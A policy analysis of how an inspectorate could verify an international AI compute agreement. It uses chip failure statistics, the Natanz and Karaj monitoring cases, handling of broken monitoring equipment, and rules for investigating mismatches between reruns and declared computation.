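### Comparing like with like

Before suspecting a host of diversion, the inspectorate should compare the host's chip failures with those of similar chips elsewhere. Epidemiologists use a similar method to compare death rates in towns with different age structures. They divide the population into age groups, apply a reference death rate to each and add up the results. The figures below are invented.

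| Group of chips | Number | Reference rate per year | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established chips | 70,000 | 1.5% | 1,050 |
| Chips in their first year | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |
| Chips from a known bad batch | 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,650 |

If the site reported 2,700 failures, a simple comparison with a 2% failure rate would give an excess of 700, more than 15 standard deviations. The comparison by group would give an excess of 50, about one standard deviation, which is no reason for suspicion.

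Each group should contain only one chip generation. Cui and colleagues decline to compare Delta directly with three older supercomputers because the GPUs differ too much. All sites need to count failures the same way. Delta's researchers merged identical errors on the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other, since one fault can fill a log. One memory error during testing persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. The Titan analysis counted only the first failure of each GPU, because a first failure can trigger later ones. The safest unit for an inspectorate to count is the physical replacement of a registered chip, which both sides can observe.

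Manufacturers' warranty data are a valuable check because they cover many customers and include production batches. But the data exclude chips whose warranty has expired, and a manufacturer may share the host's interests. The check is weakest for chips that a company designs and uses mainly in its own data centres, like Google's TPUs, because the manufacturer and the host are the same company and few outsiders have comparable chips.

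Inspectors could also check whether warning signs preceded each reported failure. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes Falcon, a system that uses routine GPU measurements to warn of faults before anyone opens a maintenance ticket. The paper cites earlier work showing that such measurements can contain signs of coming failures. Suppose 40% of genuine failures follow such a warning. Of 200 reported failures, about 80 should then have one if all were genuine. If 60 of the reports were false and had no warnings, only about 56 would have one, which is about 3.5 standard deviations below the expected 80.

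This test doesn't depend on the true failure rate, but it does need a reliable figure for the share of failures that follow warnings, and a host that planned ahead could fake the warnings. It also can't be used to judge a single chip. Ma and colleagues found the timing of major GPU failures practically unpredictable, so many genuine failures will come without warning.

### The centrifuges at Natanz

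International inspectors saw a large, unexplained rise in equipment failures at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010, several years before the nuclear deal. *Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014) reproduces the opening of a book by the journalist Kim Zetter that describes what the inspectors did.

The IAEA's cameras were outside the doors of the centrifuge rooms. Workers had to carry each centrifuge out in a plastic sleeve or an open box so that the cameras could record it. They lined up the removed machines in a control area. Inspectors came about twice a month and checked the machines for hidden uranium with a radiation detector before releasing them. The plant had about 8,700 centrifuges and normally replaced up to 10% a year. The inspectors' reports showed far more removals than that over a few weeks.

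The IAEA has not published the number of centrifuges replaced. European diplomats put it at 900 to 1,000, while Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections department, made an "educated guess" of 2,000. Zetter writes that the replacements took several weeks in December and January, but Warrick's Washington Post report, *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, gives a period of six months. At the normal rate, about 435 centrifuges would have failed in six months, with a standard deviation of 21 if failures were independent. Even over that longer period, 1,000 replacements would be 27 standard deviations above the expected number. The excess was clear, but its size did not show what caused it.

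The public record was even less informative. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), the agency's report of 18 February, lists 8,610 installed centrifuges at the end of January. Iran had disconnected some of the centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one unit. In another unit, it had emptied one cascade and was emptying a second. The report's account of Natanz does not state how many centrifuges Iran replaced or why.

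Outsiders found a likely cause later that year, after security companies discovered Stuxnet, malware that alters the speed of certain industrial motors and hides the change from operators. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared Stuxnet's code with what they knew of the plant. One attack sequence returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the centrifuge's normal frequency. Another was meant to raise them to 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the rotor would break.

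Albright and colleagues also compared units within the plant. The second unit Iran built had 11 disconnected cascades, while the first kept running almost normally. Poor manufacturing could explain the difference, but it would be odd for the second unit to contain worse machines than the first, and odder for the defects to take so long to appear. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but could not confirm that the plant used the motor controllers Stuxnet targeted, and the IAEA did not know which controllers were there.

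According to Warrick, Iranian officials gave the inspectors a different reason, saying that the machines had been idle for months and needed refurbishing. Iran's president later admitted that malware had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

The cause is still not fully settled in public. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* attributes about 1,000 replacements to Stuxnet, citing IAEA reports, although the February 2010 report does not draw that conclusion. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, treats the attack as established but calls the available sources on it opaque and selective.

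The inspectors could tolerate this uncertainty because their main task was to account for uranium, and they checked every removed machine for it. A chip agreement limits the chips themselves, so checking what is inside a removed chip and letting it go would not be enough. The inspectors also had no right to ask why Iran was replacing the machines. The 2015 deal required the IAEA to confirm a failure before Iran removed a centrifuge, and a chip agreement should give inspectors a similar right from the start.

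The host may also not know why its equipment is failing. At Natanz, Stuxnet sent false readings to the plant's own operators. An attacker who did the same in a data centre would falsify the fault logs before the host computed their fingerprints, so the inspectorate would hold accurate copies of false records.

### What failure data give away

A host has good reasons to keep its failure records private. They could reveal that a supplier's chips are unreliable, which would affect sales and contracts. Detailed failure times and locations could show when a large training run was under way and how much of it the host was losing. A military user's records could also show how much computing power was available and which spare parts were running short. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information as a drawback of their own proposal.

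The records could also help an attacker. In the Natanz case, diplomats described confidential IAEA records to a newspaper, and analysts used the agency's regular reports to judge how much damage the malware had done. One diplomat told Warrick that Iran was determined to keep any drop in production out of those reports. A host that feared sabotage might likewise delay reporting failures, making its register less accurate.

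Reporting totals instead of individual failures would reduce these risks but weaken the tests. If the host made 52 false reports in one month, a monthly total would set off the alarm about 85% of the time, but a quarterly total only 25%. Combining sites weakens the tests more. Suppose 2,000 failures are expected at each of ten sites, and one site adds 200 false ones. The excess is about 4.5 standard deviations at that site but only 1.4 in the combined total, which is within normal variation.

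Reporting only totals would also conceal little from the inspectorate, which needs a register entry for every chip that moves. It would be more useful to limit what everyone else sees. The inspectorate's staff could keep the individual entries at the site and run the tests there each month. Other governments would receive only the result of each test and national totals for each chip model. They would have to trust the inspectorate's calculations, so the parties should agree on the method in advance and let experts from several countries check it.

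The host could keep its detailed diagnoses private, as in a supervised repair. The manufacturer could replace its batch numbers with random codes, so that inspectors could see whether chips from the same batch were failing at several sites without learning how many chips the manufacturer had made. These codes offer little protection if only one or two companies use the chip.

The inspectorate could also hold back the national totals for six months, so that an attacker could not use them sooner to measure the effect of an attack. The monthly tests at each site would continue without delay.

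## When monitoring equipment fails or a faulty chip looks like cheating

Cameras, seals, sensors and network taps break too, and a broken camera can look like an attempt to hide something. A defective accelerator can also cause false suspicion. If inspectors rerun part of a computation to check the host's declaration, an undetected chip error will produce a mismatch, just as a false declaration would. In both cases the inspectorate has to respond before it knows whether anyone has cheated.

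### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges

When Iran stopped many of the inspections under the nuclear deal in February 2021, it let the IAEA's cameras keep running. The recordings stayed under seal in Iran, and inspectors would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. The cameras still needed regular servicing visits, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* quotes the agency's warning that the equipment could not go more than three months without one.

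In June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged the cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran took the cameras down and did not let the IAEA examine them until September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. One camera's data storage unit was missing. Iranian officials said the sabotage had destroyed the records, but the IAEA doubted that the unit had simply vanished. Iran also alleged, without evidence, that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the attack (Gambrell 2021, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*).

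New cameras went up in December, about six months after the attack. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) acknowledged that the workshop might have made parts during that time. The agency could no longer recover a full record of production, so it could only check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving evidence.

That same month, Iran had the agency remove all the equipment it had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras. The IAEA thought it could make up for a gap in monitoring of three to four weeks at most. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), published after more than 12 weeks without cameras, states that recovery would require Iran to hand over all its records and inspectors to check them against the stored recordings and apply extra safeguards.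 Even if everything proved complete and accurate, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming that the declared centrifuges matched the situation before February 2021.

This is because the balance equation includes production. Inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but only the cameras gave them independent evidence of how many it had made. If Iran had built a centrifuge during the gap and hidden it, the machine would be missing from both the declaration and the count, so the two would still match. In June 2026, the IAEA could give no information about Iran's current centrifuge inventory. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

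A data centre is easier to recount because it doesn't make chips. If a chip disappears while the cameras are down, the register still lists it, so a recount would show that it is missing. A gap at a chip factory or a repair centre would be more like the one at Karaj, because someone there could make or revive chips that never reach the register. In a data centre, the record most at risk is the record of computing, because no later count can show what the chips were doing while the taps were down.

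### Who may repair the inspectorate's equipment

No published study gives failure rates for monitoring equipment in an AI data centre. As an illustration, if each of the 174 eight-rack enclosures at a 100,000-chip site had ten monitoring devices, such as cameras, taps and sensors, and 5% of the devices failed each year, the site would have 87 failures a year, or about one every four days. Replacing them would have to be routine.

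Neither side will want the other to repair monitoring equipment alone. The host could disable a camera while pretending to fix it, and the inspectorate could add a hidden transmitter. The simplest solution is to replace the whole device. A host technician would mount the new one while an inspector watched, and both sides would test it. The new device would come from a batch the host had already checked by taking samples apart.

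The Karaj dispute ended in a similar way. According to USIP's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj*, the agency gave Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse, with inspectors present, before it reinstalled the cameras. If the parties to a chip agreement approved camera designs in advance and kept spares on site, they could replace a camera in about an hour instead of negotiating for months.

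The broken device should stay in view of another camera until both sides can seal it in a container. At Karaj, the host held the damaged cameras for ten weeks before inspectors saw them, so the inspectors could not tell when the storage unit had gone missing.

Cankaya's design protects network records differently. A host fails the check outright if it cannot produce the original traffic to match a fingerprint, so it gains nothing by losing evidence. This rule is harsh on a host whose storage burns down, but the host can keep copies in separate buildings.

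### Bridging a gap in coverage

The best protection against a gap in monitoring is a second device that covers the same space. If each of two cameras is out of order 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be out at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single camera. A power cut could disable both at once, so they need separate power supplies.

Different kinds of device can also cover for each other, as the table shows.

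| Failed device | Evidence that may cover the gap | Check after the repair | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Intact seals and regular attestation | Attestation of installed chips, hand count of the others | Whether someone attached an extra device |
| Seal | Camera footage of the tray | Identification of all four chips | Little, if the camera had a clear view |
| Network tap | Another tap on the same path | Test data sent over the link | Traffic that passed no other tap |
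| Radio or sound sensor | Neighbouring sensors and the shielding | Test of how much signal leaks out | Brief signals during the gap |

Inspectors can do a hand count after a short gap in monitoring. The example site in the account of the chip register had 307 trays outside its racks. At five minutes a tray, one pair of inspectors would need about 26 hours to check them, and six pairs would need a little over four hours.

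The effect of a tap failure depends on the type of tap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) distinguishes passive taps, which split off some of the light in a fibre, from active taps, which receive the traffic and send it on. If the electronics behind a passive tap fail, the traffic continues unrecorded, whereas the failure of an active tap normally takes the link down. Several taps along a path would give the inspectorate a second record. For example, if a tap at one enclosure failed, a tap where the cables leave the building would still capture traffic to the outside, but it would miss traffic between enclosures.

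### Whether the cluster should keep running

If the cluster stops whenever monitoring fails, the host gains nothing by breaking a camera. But an honest host then loses computing time when someone else's equipment fails, and a hostile inspectorate could halt a training run by sabotaging its own devices. If the cluster keeps running, the host loses no time but may be able to compute unobserved.

How much a host could do in that time depends on how many chips the gap covers. Under the assumptions in the draft treaty's commentary, and ignoring the efficiency lost by spreading the work over many chips, 100,000 GB200 accelerators could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in just over an hour. The 576 chips in one enclosure would need about eight days, and a single rack would need about two months. A four-hour gap is therefore very serious if it covers the whole site but fairly minor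 if it covers one enclosure.

The next table gives the costs of a four-hour gap at one enclosure, at the rental price of $1.80 per GPU-hour in SemiAnalysis's example. In the second row, standbys replace the enclosure's 576 chips after the run has been stopped for ten minutes.

| Response | Cost to the host | Unmonitored computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole cluster | $720,000 | None |
| Stop only the affected enclosure | About $34,000 | None |
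| Keep everything running | None | 2,300 chip-hours, or 2% of a banned run |

If all 87 failures in a year left a gap like this, stopping the cluster each time would cost the host about $63 million, while stopping only one enclosure would cost about $3 million. If the cluster always kept running, the total unmonitored time would be enough for nearly two banned runs, and a host could save its progress at the end of one gap and resume in the next.

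A reasonable rule would let the cluster keep running after a monitoring device fails, as long as another device covers the gap. If none does, the affected enclosure would have to stop after an hour or so, and the whole cluster would stop only if the inspectorate had no record of what was leaving the site. The agreement should also cap total unmonitored chip-hours per year, because a limit on each gap alone would allow many short ones. A cap of 11,000 chip-hours, for example, would be about a tenth of the chip-hours in a banned run.

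### Why an honest rerun can give a different result

Reruns test whether the host has described its computing truthfully. In Cankaya's system, the host supplies the details of the computation along with the sampled traffic, and at least three isolated computers at the site repeat the work, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. The computers release a verdict only if they agree.

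Rounding can cause a mismatch even when all the hardware works. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests it processes together.

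Inspectors could ignore small differences, but a cheat could then hide changes within that tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, were too large for meaningful checks. A 32-bit format made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

Reproducing the rounding exactly would remove the need for a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows this is possible for inference on Nvidia hardware, provided the software avoids operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The host has to record the chip model, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. The rerun can then use identical chips or imitate their rounding in software. Cankaya has demonstrated the software method on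 a small language model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

If inspectors can account for rounding, hardware faults become a much more important innocent explanation for apparent cheating. Baker and colleagues considered these faults very rare, citing studies that found at most one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 1 to 26 errors a year. But those studies counted random memory errors, and silent data corruption can also come from permanent defects in a chip's computing circuits.

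Newer data from training clusters suggest that silent corruption is much more common. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes AEGIS, a system that looks for silent corruption during training runs and slows them by 0.86%. In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 450 incidents and 325 faulty GPUs a year. Meta's interruptions from numerical errors, a category that includes silent corruption, scale to about 570 a year for a cluster of that size. These figures omit corruption that nobody detected.

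Meta's 37 interruptions of this kind came from only seven servers, but Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held that part of the model. Meta sometimes needed days even with full access to its own systems, so an agreement can't reasonably require a host to explain every mismatch within hours.

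### Faults that leave the model looking normal

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studied how a permanently defective chip affects training. The researchers simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. They then carried out 7,664 complete training runs, reproducing patterns that the chip's own protections would miss. Each run used 16 H100s, one with simulated errors, to train a 124-million- or 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers varied the number format, how often the errors occurred and when they began.

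In 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the format and model, the trained model's text-prediction score was within 1% of that of a model trained without faults. The other runs did worse or crashed. Errors in up to 1% of training steps made no measurable difference to the score, but errors in 5% or more could. Some runs looked normal throughout while their parameters drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Several models with nearly normal scores still did worse on reading and reasoning tests.

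A host could therefore have a defective chip without knowing it, and a good final model would not prove that every chip had worked correctly. Because of the drift, inspectors should also rerun short stretches from a recorded checkpoint. If they restarted from the beginning, one early error would make every later step differ.

Tyagi and colleagues used small models, one simulated defect at a time and one way of dividing the work among chips, so the percentages may not apply to a large cluster. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on real faulty servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. An inspectorate could keep such servers to test whether it can recognise a genuine fault from its reruns.

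### Telling a faulty chip from a false declaration

The first test is to repeat the computation on several other machines, and the second is to test the original chip.

| Reruns on other machines | Test of the original chip | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with one another and with the record | Unnecessary | The declaration is correct |
| Disagree with one another | Wait | A fault in the checking equipment |
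| Agree with one another but not with the record | It makes similar errors again | A faulty chip |
| Agree with one another but not with the record | It gives correct results | An intermittent fault or a false declaration |

Salpekar and colleagues describe a suitable test for the original chip, in which Meta trains a model several times on a single server, using the same data and settings that make every operation repeatable. Every run should produce identical checkpoints, so any difference reveals a fault. Some defects appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so the inspectorate would have to vary these before concluding that a chip was healthy.

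The last row of the table is the hardest case, but more samples can help distinguish a faulty chip from a wrong declaration. A faulty chip will cause mismatches in whatever job it runs, while other chips doing the same job give correct results. If the host has declared the wrong model or data, mismatches should appear on many chips in that job and stop when those chips move to other work.

The pattern of wrong numbers can also help inspectors tell a faulty chip from cheating. In the simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, one defect in a computing unit corrupted small square patches of results and flipped the same bit in each number, while a defect in a chip's fast local memory corrupted a whole row. A false declaration is unlikely to produce such patterns by accident, though a host that knew what inspectors were looking for might imitate them.

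### An agreed response to a mismatch

Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating, a random bit flip or a mistake in the checking software caused it, a difficulty Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A host that can always blame a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but if inspectors treat every technical fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms it usually produces, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end by identifying either an error or malice. The paper leaves the details open because they are partly political.

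The sequence below is one possibility, with suggested time limits.

| Step | What happens | Time limit | When the case can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun | Other machines repeat the computation and check more samples from the same job | One day | The record proves correct or the checking equipment was faulty |
| 2. Quarantine | A standby takes over, and inspectors seal the suspect chip's tray | One hour | Only after step 3 |
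| 3. Examination | Inspectors test the chip under varied heat and load | Two weeks | The chip makes errors that explain the mismatch |
| 4. Wider access | Inspectors see more of the job's data, code and logs, and question staff | 30 days | The evidence identifies a technical cause |
| 5. Referral | The inspectorate sends its evidence to the parties | Set by the treaty | The parties decide |

Quarantine comes early because a reset or a software update could remove the evidence. It disrupts the host little, since training continues on the standby. Access to code and data comes later because it puts the host's secrets at greater risk. The two weeks for examination allow for faults as hard to find as Meta's. The inspectorate should be able to report that it could not find the cause, because some intermittent faults will never reappear and requiring a verdict would encourage it to guess.

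### How many unexplained mismatches to tolerate

The parties could agree on how many unexplained cases to allow. The number would depend on how much computing each check covers. Suppose that 325 chips at a site of 100,000 become faulty each year, as the AEGIS data suggest, and that each stays in service for 30 days and corrupts 1% of its results. The site would have about 27 faulty chips at any time. If each check covered a training step on all 100,000 chips, about a quarter of the checks would find an error. If each check covered only the work of one eight-chip server, 3,000 checks a month would find an error less than once a year on average.

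With checks of that smaller size, an honest host would exceed a budget of three mismatches a year in fewer than 1% of years. But the budget would also make cheating harder to detect. A banned training run needs only about 0.013% of the yearly computing capacity of 100,000 GB200s. If a host concealed one with false declarations, the checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false declaration, but only a 78% chance of finding more than three mismatches in total.

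Inspectors should therefore investigate every mismatch, but count only the unexplained ones against the budget. If they confirm that a chip is faulty, the host would have to take it out of service. Otherwise the host could keep a chip it knew to be defective and blame it for false results. Early removal would also help honest hosts. If Meta had been able to withdraw each of its seven faulty servers after its first interruption, it would have avoided the other 30 interruptions.

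The parties also need to agree on a limit to how often the inspectorate's computer may disagree with the other two. Cankaya points out that a checking device could leak secrets by reporting a mismatch on purpose, since each false alarm can convey one bit of information. If the inspectorate's computer exceeded the limit, the host should be able to suspend the checks on that machine and have it examined.
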